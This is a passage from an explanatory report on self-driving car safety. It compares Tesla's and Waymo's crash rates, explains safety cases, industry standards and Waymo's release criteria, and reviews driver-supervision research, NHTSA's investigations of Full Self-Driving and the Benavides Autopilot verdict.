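| 3 of 14 (the 22% share in the IIHS study) | 3.8 | 1.1 times |
| 7 of 14 | 8.8 | 2.5 times |
| All 14 | 17.5 | 5 times |

The first row is probably too favorable to Tesla. The 22% share comes from years when companies had to report any contact, but Tesla started its service just after NHTSA raised the damage threshold for reporting. Tesla had also redacted its crash descriptions, so nobody outside the company could sort them the way IIHS sorted Waymo's.

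Comparing Tesla with Waymo avoids the problem with police reports, because both companies report crashes under the same federal order. Waymo had 372 driverless crashes between 2021 and 2024, or 7.4 per million miles. Tesla's rate was 17.5, with an uncertainty interval of 10 to 29. The rules at the time required Waymo to report some minor contacts that Tesla did not have to report, but IIHS had already removed some trivial incidents from Waymo's count, and the two companies drove on different streets. Tesla's record still looks worse, even though an employee who could intervene was on board for nearly all of its miles up to that point.

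Those early crashes are weak evidence about today's service, which runs newer software without monitors. By September 2026, Tesla's taxis had driven about a million miles unsupervised. Waymo's baseline for Austin implies that human drivers would have about 2.3 airbag crashes over that distance, so a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have a 10% chance of having none. Even a record with no airbag crashes would therefore not yet show that Tesla's driverless taxis are safer than human drivers.

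### Tesla's figures for supervised driving

Tesla has far more miles from private owners who use Full Self-Driving (Supervised). In November 2025 it reported about 5 million miles between major collisions with the system on, compared with 699,000 for the average American driver, an apparent sevenfold improvement. A major collision is roughly one in which an airbag goes off, and Tesla counts it if the system was active at any time in the five seconds before impact.

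Tesla's comparison uses a reasonable outcome and a huge sample, but its baseline is much weaker. Tesla's cars are newer than the average car, and they have automatic emergency braking whether or not the owner uses Full Self-Driving. Even without Autopilot, the company's simpler driver assistance, Teslas went 993,000 miles between crashes in the third quarter of 2025, compared with a national figure of 702,000, according to the company's older quarterly reports.

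Owners also choose when to switch the system on. Suppose cars have 0.5 major crashes per million miles on freeways and 2 on city streets, whether or not the system is on. If freeways make up 90% of the miles driven with the system on and 30% of the miles driven manually, the crash rates will be 0.65 and 1.55 per million miles. The system will appear to prevent 58% of major crashes even though it prevents none. Comparing freeway and city crash rates separately helps, but owners may still take over in heavy rain or at a confusing junction. If they crash more than five seconds after taking over, the crash counts as manual driving.

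The largest difference between Tesla's figure and Waymo's is that a Tesla has a person behind the wheel, who prevents some crashes, as Waymo's test drivers did in Phoenix. An insurer could use Tesla's figure to price a policy for a car with an attentive driver, after comparing crash rates with the system on and off for the same owners in the same cars on the same types of road.

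## Building and checking a safety case

When a company first sends out a car with nobody at the wheel, it has no driverless crash record. It has to rely on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The company needs to make that case again for every new city and software release. A strong case also justifies the starting confidence that the mileage calculations depend on.

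Other industries adopted safety cases after disasters. A fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988, and the public inquiry recommended that operators submit a safety case for each offshore installation.

### The parts of the argument

Suppose a taxi company claims that its cars stop at every red light in Phoenix. Its evidence is a log of 200,000 approaches to red lights, with no failures. The argument is the reason the log supports the claim, perhaps that it covers every junction in the service area, by day and night, with the same software the cars will use when carrying passengers. The argument also depends on assumptions, for example that the car's map includes every traffic light.

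The last part is a list of known doubts, which safety engineers call defeaters. For example, a road crew might put up a temporary light that isn't on any map. The company can answer that doubt by testing the car on temporary lights, or it can narrow the claim. The word "every" is also a problem, because by the 3/n rule, 200,000 approaches without a failure show only that the car fails less often than about once in 67,000 approaches.

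Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree, in which each claim splits into smaller ones until every branch ends in evidence. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has warned that this encourages confirmation bias, because people trying to show that a system is safe tend to collect evidence that supports that conclusion. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes a newer method, Assurance 2.0. To counter this bias, the method makes defeaters, or doubts about the case, a formal part of the structure. A reviewer short of time should read these doubts first and distrust a case that lists none.

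### What each standard contributes

Suppose a driverless car hits a truck that has stalled across its lane. If the brake controller failed, the hazard falls under ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions. Engineers using the standard rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises, and whether the people involved could still prevent the harm. The last rating usually assumes a driver who can brake or steer, so it is hard to apply to a driverless taxi.

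The same crash could happen with every part working as designed. Low sun might wash out the camera image, or the requirements might omit trucks lying across a lane. ISO 21448 covers such hazards. It sorts situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Engineers then search for unknown hazards and reduce the risk from known ones until what remains is acceptable. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that the standard also requires a process for monitoring vehicles after launch.

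UL 4600 covers the safety case as a whole. It lists topics the case must address and requires companies to keep measuring after launch whether the case still holds. But each company defines "safe" for itself, so conforming to the standard doesn't show that the company chose a demanding definition.

ISO/TS 5083 extends the first two standards to automated driving, mainly at levels 3 and 4, where nobody is watching the road. A draft called for explicit criteria for accepting the risk from each known source of harm, tied to the intended use and operating conditions. A companion document, ISO/PAS 8800, covers AI components. According to *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800 sets out what engineers must achieve but not how to verify or measure it.

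An insurer who hears "We comply with ISO 26262" therefore learns how the company deals with broken parts, but almost nothing about whether the car recognises a stalled truck.

### How Waymo builds its case

Waymo set out its approach in a 2023 paper, *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues). The safety case's top claim is that the driverless taxi service poses no unreasonable risk. Waymo divides the hazards into three layers: the vehicle's design (for example, a blind spot between sensors), its driving (passing too close to a cyclist) and the running of the service (an intruder getting into a car).

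For each hazard, engineers trace the steps from a trigger to an injury. Glare might make the car misjudge a gap, which causes harm only if someone is in the way and nobody avoids the collision. Waymo can measure performance at any of these steps without waiting for crashes. It then sets acceptance criteria and checks that together they cover minor and severe outcomes, conflicts started by its own car and by others, and normal and partly failed systems. The criteria must also cover averages and single events, because a good average can hide one intolerable kind of mistake.

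Each criterion needs two supporting claims: that it is reasonable, and that a test gives credible evidence that it has been met. Waymo records these claims in a table with columns for limitations and rejected alternatives, partly in response to Leveson's criticism. The people who write the safety case don't run the tests, and another internal reviewer looks for bias.

Favarò and colleagues all work for Waymo, however, and their paper presents a method without the evidence. They also concede that a well-made argument doesn't mean the driving system is good.

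### Twelve criteria for a release

Two years later, Waymo published *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), which lists its twelve criteria for approving new software and deployments.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Causes of hazards, and whether engineers have completed and verified the fixes |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and how much harm would follow |
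| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its tests, and the risk from any that has not |
| Collision avoidance | Simulated conflicts that other road users start |
| Predicted collision risk | Predicted crash rates by severity, against a human baseline |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Compliance in test scenarios and in driving |
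| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Situations likely to cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each known bug |
| Risk management | Missing requirements, and deadlines for risks above "very low" |
| Field safety | New problems on the road, and whether to suspend service |

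The person responsible for each method reports on the proposed release. A committee of senior leaders turns the reports into a recommendation, and a safety board decides. The board also sets the pace of the rollout, the maximum mileage and the share of miles in each city. For example, it can allow fewer miles in a city with heavier rain until it is more confident in the software.

No criterion can formally block a deployment on its own, although single events have blocked or restricted deployments in the past. The final decision is a judgement because, according to Waymo, nobody can yet combine all the different risks into one number. This lets the board act on a warning that a formula would miss, but it also lets a board under commercial pressure explain away a bad result. Waymo limits that danger by setting its targets before each evaluation, but it doesn't publish them.

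An outsider can therefore see that Waymo examines sensible things, but not how narrowly a release passed. A regulator could ask for the targets and results of the last five releases and of any release the board refused. Waymo (2025) says no autonomous vehicle company had previously shared this much detail about its safety processes.

### Comparison with an attentive driver

Waymo has explained its collision avoidance test in the most detail. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes simulations of conflicts that someone else starts, such as a car running a red light or a pedestrian stepping out from behind a truck. Waymo runs each conflict once with its own software and once with a model of a driver who is sober and already looking at the danger. It calls this model NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict".

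The model's reaction time comes from recordings of human drivers and follows a straight line:

reaction time = intercept + slope × time the danger takes to become clear

A car that swerves in produces a faster reaction than one that drifts across. Waymo can make the test stricter by lowering the intercept, and it uses a lower one for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists. The model then tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps whichever works best, whereas a real driver has to choose without knowing the outcome.

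The standard is a model of a driver who is always attentive. No human driver is, so the standard is higher than the human average. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, replacing the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake with the model reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%.

Before Waymo opened driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, it ran more than 13,000 such scenarios, nearly half of them with pedestrians or cyclists, and sorted them into 35 groups. Its software had to do at least as well as the model in every group at avoiding both collisions and serious injuries, and it did. Checking each group separately prevents good results with turning cars from offsetting bad results with cyclists, though a weakness can still go unnoticed within a group.

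Kusano and colleagues checked the simulator by repeating about 70 scenarios on a test track with dummies. The simulator produced at least as many collisions as the track did, so it did not overstate the software's safety in those scenarios.

Waymo also checked whether the library of scenarios was complete by reviewing 419 simulated collisions from occasions when a test driver had taken over and another road user had started the conflict. The library didn't cover 106 of them, including 46 in which vehicles left parking spaces or driveways in new ways. Waymo added the missing scenarios. But a gap of 25% is large for a company with more than ten years of road testing, and most drivers are used to cars pulling out of driveways.

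Interpreting the scores also takes judgement. One release had more simulated collisions with crossing pedestrians than the previous one, because it braked early and hard where the older software had passed close by. Waymo's engineers judged the new behaviour more cautious and accepted it, since it still met the standard. That seems reasonable, but a reviewer would want to see such decisions written down.

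The test leaves out conflicts that Waymo's own car starts, as well as sensor failures. It also includes few situations that an attentive person would easily survive, because they don't help separate good drivers from bad ones. But software can fail where such a person would not. A car might drive into an empty closed lane even though no other road user has made a mistake, so success on this test is little evidence that it would stay out.

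### The audit, and what other companies publish

In November 2025 Waymo announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its safety case programme and its remote assistance. Waymo said the work took several months (quoted in CleanTechnica, 2025). EVMagz reports that the audit criteria included a best-practice guide from an industry consortium and ISO 15026-2, an international standard for assurance cases.

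Waymo (2025) quotes a TÜV SÜD director on "procedural rigor and implementation evidence". Such an audit can establish that a company follows its own process and holds the evidence it cites. It is much weaker evidence that the targets are strict enough, or that a particular release met them. A city official should ask for the full audit report, including any faults the auditors found.

Aurora, which runs driverless trucks in Texas, published an outline of its safety case online in 2021. The top claim is that Aurora's vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Supporting claims are that the vehicles drive proficiently, fail safely, keep improving and resist misuse, and that the company is trustworthy. The outline shows Aurora's reasoning, but the evidence for these claims is private. Favarò and colleagues also mention a framework from Gatik, another trucking company, for having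 its safety case assessed.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has published safety reports that focus on the design of its purpose-built vehicle, including backup systems for braking and steering. Tesla's public safety material is mainly crash rates and mileage. Those figures could be evidence in a safety case, but outsiders have to guess at the argument connecting them to a claim about driverless cars.

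### A worked example: the closed freeway lane

A safety case might claim that "the vehicle will not drive on in a closed freeway lane", which matters after Waymo's trouble with construction zones in 2026. The claim needs more precise wording before anyone can test it. A lane is closed if cones, barriers, signs, flares or a person directing traffic indicate that traffic must stay out, even when nothing physically blocks the way. "Drive on" means continuing past the point where a careful driver would have stopped or moved over. The claim also needs an exception for when a police officer waves traffic into the lane.

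The claim also has to specify the software release, the freeways and the top speed, which is 65 mph here. It might depend on the sensors being clean and on road crews setting out their cones correctly. Relying on correctly placed cones is unsafe because wind and passing trucks knock them over, so the tests should include badly marked closures.

| Sub-claim | Evidence that would support it | Finding that would defeat it |
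|---|---|---|
| The vehicle sees the closure | Detection distances for each type of closure, by day, at night and in rain, at sites absent from the training data | It repeatedly detects one type too late to stop |
| It ranks the closure above competing hazards | Closed-loop and track tests in which a truck merges or a car follows closely as the lane ends | It enters the closure to keep its distance from the truck when braking would have avoided both |
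| It slows when unsure | Speed records from ambiguous sites and from closures that the software first misread | It misreads a closure with high confidence and keeps its speed |
| It gets help | Time from request to usable answer, at the busiest hours and with a weak phone signal | The answer comes too late, or staff send the car into the closure |
| It leaves safely | Track tests that start inside a closure, with dummy workers and fast traffic alongside | It stops where traffic can hit it, or drives past workers to reach an exit |

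The first sub-claim is harder to support than it looks. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, by Koopman and the law professor William Widen, describes a lane left open for construction vehicles. It has no barrier, and only the "road closed" signs in the neighbouring lanes show that other traffic should keep out. A test set with only neat rows of cones would miss this case.

Slowing, getting help and leaving safely matter mainly when the car has failed to recognise or avoid the closure, so the evidence for them has to come from those failures. Suppose a car misreads 1 closure in 100 and slows down in time at 90% of confusing sites. The 90% may not hold for the closures it misreads, because software that mistakes an empty closed lane for an open one may assign full confidence to that reading. If the car slows for only 20% of those closures, it drives on at 1 closure in 125, rather than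 the 1 in 1,000 implied by the 90% figure. A fleet that meets 500 closures a week would then make this mistake four times a week instead of once a fortnight.

A car also has to slow down before a remote worker can be of use. If the worker needs ten seconds to answer, a car still travelling at 65 mph covers about 290 metres in that time, while a fairly gentle stop takes about 140 metres.

To show that the car fails at fewer than 1 in 1,000 closures, the company must test it on about 3,000 varied closures without a failure. Most of those would have to be simulated, so the company must also show that its simulator reproduces how real cones, signs and workers look to the sensors.

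In Waymo's scheme, this one claim involves at least five criteria: rules of the road, high severity, impeded progress, risk management and field safety. A weakness in the claim could therefore look minor in each of five separate reports. A regulator should ask who at the company is responsible for the whole claim.

### What learned software makes harder

An engineer can write the requirement "do not enter a closed lane", but a neural network learns what a closed lane looks like from examples, which may be incomplete. In Koopman and Widen's illustration, a network that has seen too few people in yellow clothing may not recognise a worker in yellow as someone directing traffic, or as a person at all. It might also treat emergency tape as a harmless strip of plastic. Tests based on the written requirement won't expose such a gap unless somebody thinks to include yellow clothing.

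ISO 21448 is designed for incomplete specifications, but Koopman and Widen object that it still relies on engineers finding enough of the hazards before launch. That may be impossible if there are many different hazards that each occur rarely. The safety case should then state how much uncertainty remains and how the company will detect new hazards in service.

Using a single network to turn sensor data into steering also makes it harder to support the sub-claims separately, because the network may have no intermediate result that shows whether the car detected the cones. The company can still change one thing at a time, such as by removing cones from a simulated closure, and check that the car's path changes when it should. These tests give evidence about how the car behaves, but they don't explain why it behaves that way.

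Some newer systems, called vision-language-action models, take camera images and written or spoken instructions, and produce both a driving action and a comment explaining it. The comment helps only if tests show that it matches what the car does, because the network could produce a sensible comment alongside a bad path.

Instructions also create a new hazard, since a passenger might tell the car to reverse while someone is standing behind it. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) offers two reusable argument templates, one for rejecting dangerous instructions and one for accepting safe ones. The paper applies them to SimLingo, a research system, in nine situations such as changing lanes and overtaking. Its top claim is that SimLingo is safe enough to use, but the claim is stated for the CARLA simulator, so the argument can't support use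 on a road. The templates are still useful for cases like the closed-lane argument, which would need another sub-claim if a passenger could tell the taxi to take the empty lane.

Averages can mislead in safety arguments too. *When and How Severely* (2026) builds a safety argument for a driving model whose sensor data contain noise, and sets a separate noise limit for each of six scenarios. A single limit for all six was stricter than necessary in four of them. Two kinds of noise could also produce the same average error in the planned path but different shares of severe failures. For the closed lane, a company should report results by type of closure and by the potential severity of each failure.

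Because retraining can change behaviour elsewhere, the company has to repeat the closed-lane tests for each release. Kusano and colleagues use a fixed set of scenarios partly so that they can compare releases directly. But engineers may gradually tune the software to that set. An outside reviewer could guard against this by keeping some closures secret.

A separate rule-based check can keep part of the safety argument valid for longer. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, finds that public evidence for end-to-end systems is still mostly benchmark scores, with formal proofs far behind. It predicts that practical systems will need a mechanism that monitors or limits the network while the car drives. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) describes a guard that applies traffic rules much as Koopman's "checker" does, and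 replaces an unsafe command with the closest safe one. The guard raised task success by 15% without any retraining.

The guard's rules stay the same when engineers update the network, so evidence about the rules can carry over. But the guard gets its description of the scene from the driving system, so evidence that this description is accurate may not carry over. If the network misses the cones, the guard won't apply even a perfect rule against entering closed lanes. The safety argument would be stronger if the guard had its own way of detecting obstacles.

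### Is "absence of unreasonable risk" enough?

Waymo's top claim uses the car industry's usual definition of safety, the absence of unreasonable risk. In ISO 26262, risk combines the probability and severity of harm, and harm means injury to people. A risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in the circumstances by society's moral standards.

Koopman and Widen think this is too weak for cars without drivers. A robotaxi that stops in front of a fire engine may not injure anyone directly, but the delay can cause a death elsewhere. Companies also tend to assess hazards one at a time, which can hide a pattern. In one of their hypothetical cases, automation halves all road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. If 18 of every 100 victims were pedestrians before, about the US share, 36 of every 50 would be pedestrians now. Many people would reject that trade despite the lower total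 risk.

Koopman and Widen propose defining acceptable safety as meeting a set of constraints. Low overall risk is one constraint, and others could forbid negligent driving or shifting risk onto vulnerable groups. They also include following industry standards and meeting regulators' limits on particular behaviours. Under their proposal, a company may not trade one constraint for another. Koopman told Autonomous Vehicle International that a company should optimise for anything else, including profit, only after satisfying all the constraints. In *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, Koopman (2025) describes the present definition of safety as "not dangerous enough to be recalled" and compares it to choosing food because it contains no poison.

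There are good reasons to keep the old definition. US law already defines vehicle safety in terms of unreasonable risk. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that the UN and EU rules for automated driving use the idea consistently, which gives developers reasonably clear terms, although neither explicitly allows for broader ideas of safety. "Unreasonable" is also broad enough to cover much of what Koopman and Widen want. Waymo's criteria cover blocked traffic, road rules and pedestrians as well as crash rates, so Koopman and Widen's criticism applies more to the company's publicity than to its published method.

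Constraints also create problems. Somebody has to decide whose demands count, and those demands can conflict, as when a car must break a traffic rule to let an ambulance through. Applied strictly, constraints could also keep a service off the road for failing one of them, even if the service prevented hundreds of injuries.

A self-driving taxi that drives through an empty work zone at 3 a.m. is unlikely to hurt anyone, so a calculation of probability and severity might pass it. But the same failure could kill a worker the next afternoon. A regulator can keep "no unreasonable risk" as the legal minimum and also require the safety case to include a separate claim, with its own evidence, that the vehicle stays out of closed lanes. A low average crash rate would not make up for failing to support that claim.

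## Checking the human who is meant to take over

A company that can't show its software handles every situation can make a person responsible for the rest. It then also needs evidence that the person can take over. The evidence required depends on who has to notice the problem and how long the person has to act.

| Arrangement | What the person must notice | Time to act |
|---|---|---|
| Driver who must watch throughout (level 2) | A hazard, and the fact that the car isn't responding to it | Sometimes a second or two, possibly with no warning |
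| Driver who may look away (level 3) | An alert, and then the traffic | Usually about ten seconds |
| Remote staff | The answer to a question from the car | As long as the car can safely wait |

### A driver who must watch throughout

Unlike an ordinary driver, a driver supervising a level 2 system must work out, after she sees a hazard, whether the car is about to deal with it. For a moment, she can't feel whether the car will brake late or not at all.

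Suppose her car is following a van at 65 mph, or 29 metres per second. The van changes lanes and reveals a stalled truck 120 metres ahead. Braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs 60 metres to stop (29² / (2 × 7)). The other 60 metres give her about two seconds to start braking.

| Delay before hard braking | Distance covered first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | 44 m | Stops 16 m short of the truck |
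| 2.5 seconds | 73 m | Hits the truck at 30 mph |
| 4 seconds | 116 m | Hits the truck at 63 mph |

The first row describes an alert person driving the car herself. In the second row, she is just as alert but waits one more second to see whether the car will brake. In the third row, she also has to look up from her phone.

An experiment on a test track suggests that the second row is a real danger. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, had 76 people supervise a very reliable self-driving car for about half an hour. The car then failed to react to an object in its lane, either a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders kept the participants' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of them (28%) crashed while looking at the object, which they had seen but expected the car to deal with.

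Many cars monitor the driver by checking for hands on the wheel or eyes on the road. These checks can catch a driver who is on the phone, but they can't show whether she is ready to overrule the car. Drivers also learn what the checks require. In a 2024 study of Tesla's Autopilot by IIHS, the insurers' research body, 14 people drove about 12,000 miles with the system on and set off 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. They usually responded within a few seconds by nudging the wheel, which stopped the warning whether or not they were paying more attention to the road.

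### Why supervision can get worse as the system improves

Around 2013, Google lent self-driving cars to employees for their commutes and filmed them. *The Handoff Problem (Updated)* (2026), a blog post, quotes the journalist John Markoff's account of the footage, in which employees climbed into the back seat while the car was moving. Test drivers also dozed off. John Krafcik, who later ran Waymo, said it was hard for such people to take over "because they have lost contextual awareness". Google gave up on handing control back to a person and set out to build a car that needed no driver.

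Those employees had little reason to watch, because the car rarely needed them. A system that makes a mistake every few minutes keeps its driver alert. If it makes one a year, she spends hundreds of hours watching for nothing. The crash rate depends on how often the system makes a dangerous error and how often the driver fails to catch it:

| | Dangerous errors | Errors the driver misses | Crashes |
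|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, alert driver | 1 per 100 miles | 1 in 1,000 | 1 per 100,000 miles |
| Better system, bored driver | 1 per 10,000 miles | 1 in 5 | 1 per 50,000 miles |
| Better system, fairly alert driver | 1 per 10,000 miles | 1 in 50 | 1 per 500,000 miles |

In this invented example, a system that makes one-hundredth as many errors produces twice as many crashes if the driver becomes 200 times more likely to miss an error. If she becomes only 20 times more likely to miss one, crashes fall by 80%. Better software can therefore make supervised driving safer or more dangerous, and a company can't tell which from the software's error rate alone.

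Drivers may also lose skill. *The Handoff Problem (Updated)* describes a hypothetical car that needs its owner to take over only once every 15,000 miles. She would drive perhaps 50 times in her life, each time in a situation the software could not handle.

Raffi Krikorian, who once ran Uber's self-driving division and trained its drivers to intervene, described his own crash in *The Atlantic* in 2026. At first he used Tesla's Full Self-Driving only on highways, but after a successful trial closer to home he began using it routinely on local roads too. He had used the system for three years when, during a turn, the steering wheel jerked one way and then the other and the car slowed unexpectedly. He turned the wheel to take over, and the car hit a wall.

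Krikorian's memory of the crash is hazy, and part of his account comes from his son, who was in the back seat. He doesn't know what the system was doing, so we can't tell from his account whether the software, his steering or both together caused the crash. His expert knowledge of the problem didn't protect him from it. He also cites an IIHS study in which drivers became more than six times as likely to look at their phones after a month of using adaptive cruise control, which manages only speed and following distance.

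Paid supervisors do better when their employer trains and watches them. Waymo's test drivers around Phoenix in 2019 prevented more contacts than actually occurred. But trained drivers can still stop paying attention. In March 2018, after Krikorian had left Uber, one of the company's test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was streaming a television show on a phone.

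### The investigations of Full Self-Driving

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by Teslas running Full Self-Driving, covering an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles. The opening document, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), lists 58 reports, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries and no deaths.

Most of the reports are about cars that ran red lights or moved into oncoming lanes. In six crashes, a Tesla entered an intersection against a red light and collided with other vehicles. At least some of the Teslas had first come to a complete stop. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action.

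A car that stops correctly at a red light and then sets off while the light is still red is especially hard to supervise. The driver has just seen it stop as it should, and has only a moment to react before it reaches the crossing traffic. NHTSA is asking whether the system can act so unexpectedly that the driver has no real chance to supervise it. Some drivers complained that the car gave no warning of what it was about to do.

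By December 2025 NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from Tesla and 4 media reports. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), the agency's investigators asked Tesla for a timeline of every crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation and including the system's assessment of whether the driver was paying attention. They also asked whether an attentive driver could have intervened in time. The answers would distinguish drivers who weren't watching from drivers who had no time to intervene, which the number of crashes can't do. The investigation was still running in March 2026, according to the electric vehicle news site Electrek.

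NHTSA opened a separate investigation in October 2024, after four Tesla crashes in glare, fog or other poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. The cars rely entirely on cameras, and their software is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver. By 18 March 2026, when the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, it had identified nine crashes. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) states that in the crashes the agency reviewed, the system didn't detect the problem or didn't warn the driver until immediately before impact.

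Tesla began work on a better detector in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. The company concluded that the new version might have affected three of the nine crashes. The agency also suspects that it hasn't seen every relevant crash, because gaps in Tesla's data made some hard to identify.

The engineering analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and could lead NHTSA to seek a recall, according to Transport Topics. The agency was still gathering evidence in July 2026, when its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for more data, including the messages and test records behind "Radar Saves Us", an internal document Tesla had already handed over. The letter states that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the system's vision was impaired, or that it was up to them to intervene. This is a problem even for an attentive driver, because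 she may see well enough through the windscreen while the cameras are dazzled, without any warning that they are.

Neither investigation shows how often supervision fails, because successful takeovers, which drivers may never report, are missing from the count. One such takeover became public in August 2026, when Lei Xing, a motoring journalist, posted a video of his Tesla approaching a railway crossing at 9 mph with the lights flashing and a train coming. The car slowed, then tried to cross, and he braked. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much*, counts this as at least the third such incident that Electrek had documented that year.

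Xing had two advantages, an obvious hazard and a low speed. Allowing 1.5 seconds for the driver to react, a car needs about 7 metres to stop from 9 mph and about 104 metres from 65 mph. Supervision that works in a car park or a slow queue may therefore be useless on a fast road. Companies should report takeovers separately by speed for this reason.

Crash reports can also make a system look worse than it was. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described federal filings that listed one of the two systems as engaged, but a system can be engaged without causing the crash. In another fatal crash, a Tesla ran into a family's home in Texas. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash,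 NTSB Says*.

### The Benavides verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, or 55 metres every two seconds, and crashed, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. A Florida jury had to decide who was responsible.

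In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. The judgment requires Tesla to pay more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages (Marquette Law School, 2025). Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026).

The plaintiffs argued that the car lacked three safeguards: a limit restricting Autopilot to suitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside its lane. The first two deal directly with supervision. A company that knows its drivers will sometimes look away can restrict the system to places where a lapse is less dangerous, or detect the lapse sooner.

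The plaintiffs also pointed to a video Tesla released in 2016, which showed a car driving itself and stated that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons". Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* (2025) reports that the footage was later revealed to be staged. A driver who believes such a message has less reason to watch the road, so a company's advertising is evidence about how well its customers will supervise the car.

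Tesla's appeal is pending in the federal appeals court in Atlanta. In July 2026 business groups argued for reversal in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They argue that McGee was pressing the accelerator and so had overridden the car's safety features, that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that everyone knew a driver had to watch the road. They also warn that braking for objects outside the lane can cause false alarms and rear-end crashes, and that large verdicts will discourage companies from adding safety features at all. According to Electrek, Florida's attorney general has also made arguments in the case that overlap with a failed state bill to limit manufacturers' liability.

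McGee's use of the accelerator is the strongest point in Tesla's favour, because it makes the crash partly a case of a person overriding a machine. But it doesn't refute the claim about driver monitoring, since a camera that detected McGee looking down could have warned him whether he or the car was controlling the speed. The appeal may settle the separate question of whether Florida law required such a camera in 2019.

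The jury's percentages divide legal responsibility and don't measure what caused the crash. They also concern a 2019 car with older software. The verdict still matters to insurers because it shows that a manufacturer can owe money even when a jury puts most of the blame on the driver. If it survives the appeal, manufacturers will have a strong reason to monitor drivers closely.

### Whether supervised driving still prevents crashes

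Supervised systems could reduce crashes even if they make drivers less attentive. Suppose a person driving alone fails to respond to 1 hazard in 1,000. With assistance, the car handles 99% of hazards, but the driver becomes ten times as likely to miss each of the rest. Together they miss only 1 hazard in 10,000. A tired driver might benefit even more, since the car stays in its lane when she nods off.

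This calculation leaves out hazards that the system creates, such as a turn into oncoming traffic. It also assumes that the car's failures don't coincide with the driver's. Low sun can dazzle both, and a driver who relaxes because the car has driven well all morning is least prepared to take over when it fails.

There is little evidence that the benefit is real. Tesla reports that cars using Full Self-Driving travel about seven times as many miles between major collisions as the average American driver, but the two groups differ in their cars, roads and owners. Senator Markey's office (2026) wrote to NHTSA in June that Tesla appeared to have promoted the system with "misleading and incomplete safety statistics", citing a Reuters investigation. Markey has long criticized Tesla, but the comparison is flawed regardless of his view of the company.

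Independent research gives clearer support to simpler features. IIHS has found that automatic emergency braking roughly halves the rate at which cars hit the vehicle in front. In 2024 it reported little evidence that adding partial automation, which steers and controls speed continuously, prevents further crashes. Partial automation relies on the person to step in when it fails, while emergency braking assists someone who is still driving. The IIHS work covered systems older and simpler than Tesla's current Full Self-Driving, so it can't rule out a benefit from that system.

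The fairest test would switch the system on and off at random for the same owners. Until someone publishes such a test, a regulator can accept that supervised driving may help without treating the benefit as proved. An insurer shouldn't give a discount for it beyond the one already given for the car's emergency braking.

### A driver who may look away

At level 3 the car has to recognise that it needs the driver and alert her early enough. She then has to put down what she is doing, look around, understand the traffic and choose what to do.

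UN rules for level 3 systems, which apply in Europe and Japan, normally give the driver at least ten seconds to take over before the car begins to stop by itself. In ten seconds, a car covers about 180 metres at 40 mph and about 290 at 65 mph. The faster the car, the further ahead it has to recognise a situation it can't handle. Debris behind a truck is harder to foresee at that distance than a planned motorway exit.

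Ten seconds is longer than most people need to touch the controls. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. But averages from urgent tests with prepared volunteers can mislead. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 people in a simulator took control at their own pace at 70 mph. The median was about 4.6 seconds when they were watching the road and 6.1 seconds when they were reading, and individual times ran from about 2 seconds to 26. The slowest might have hurried in an emergency, but a company that allows only the average time will still give many of its customers too little.

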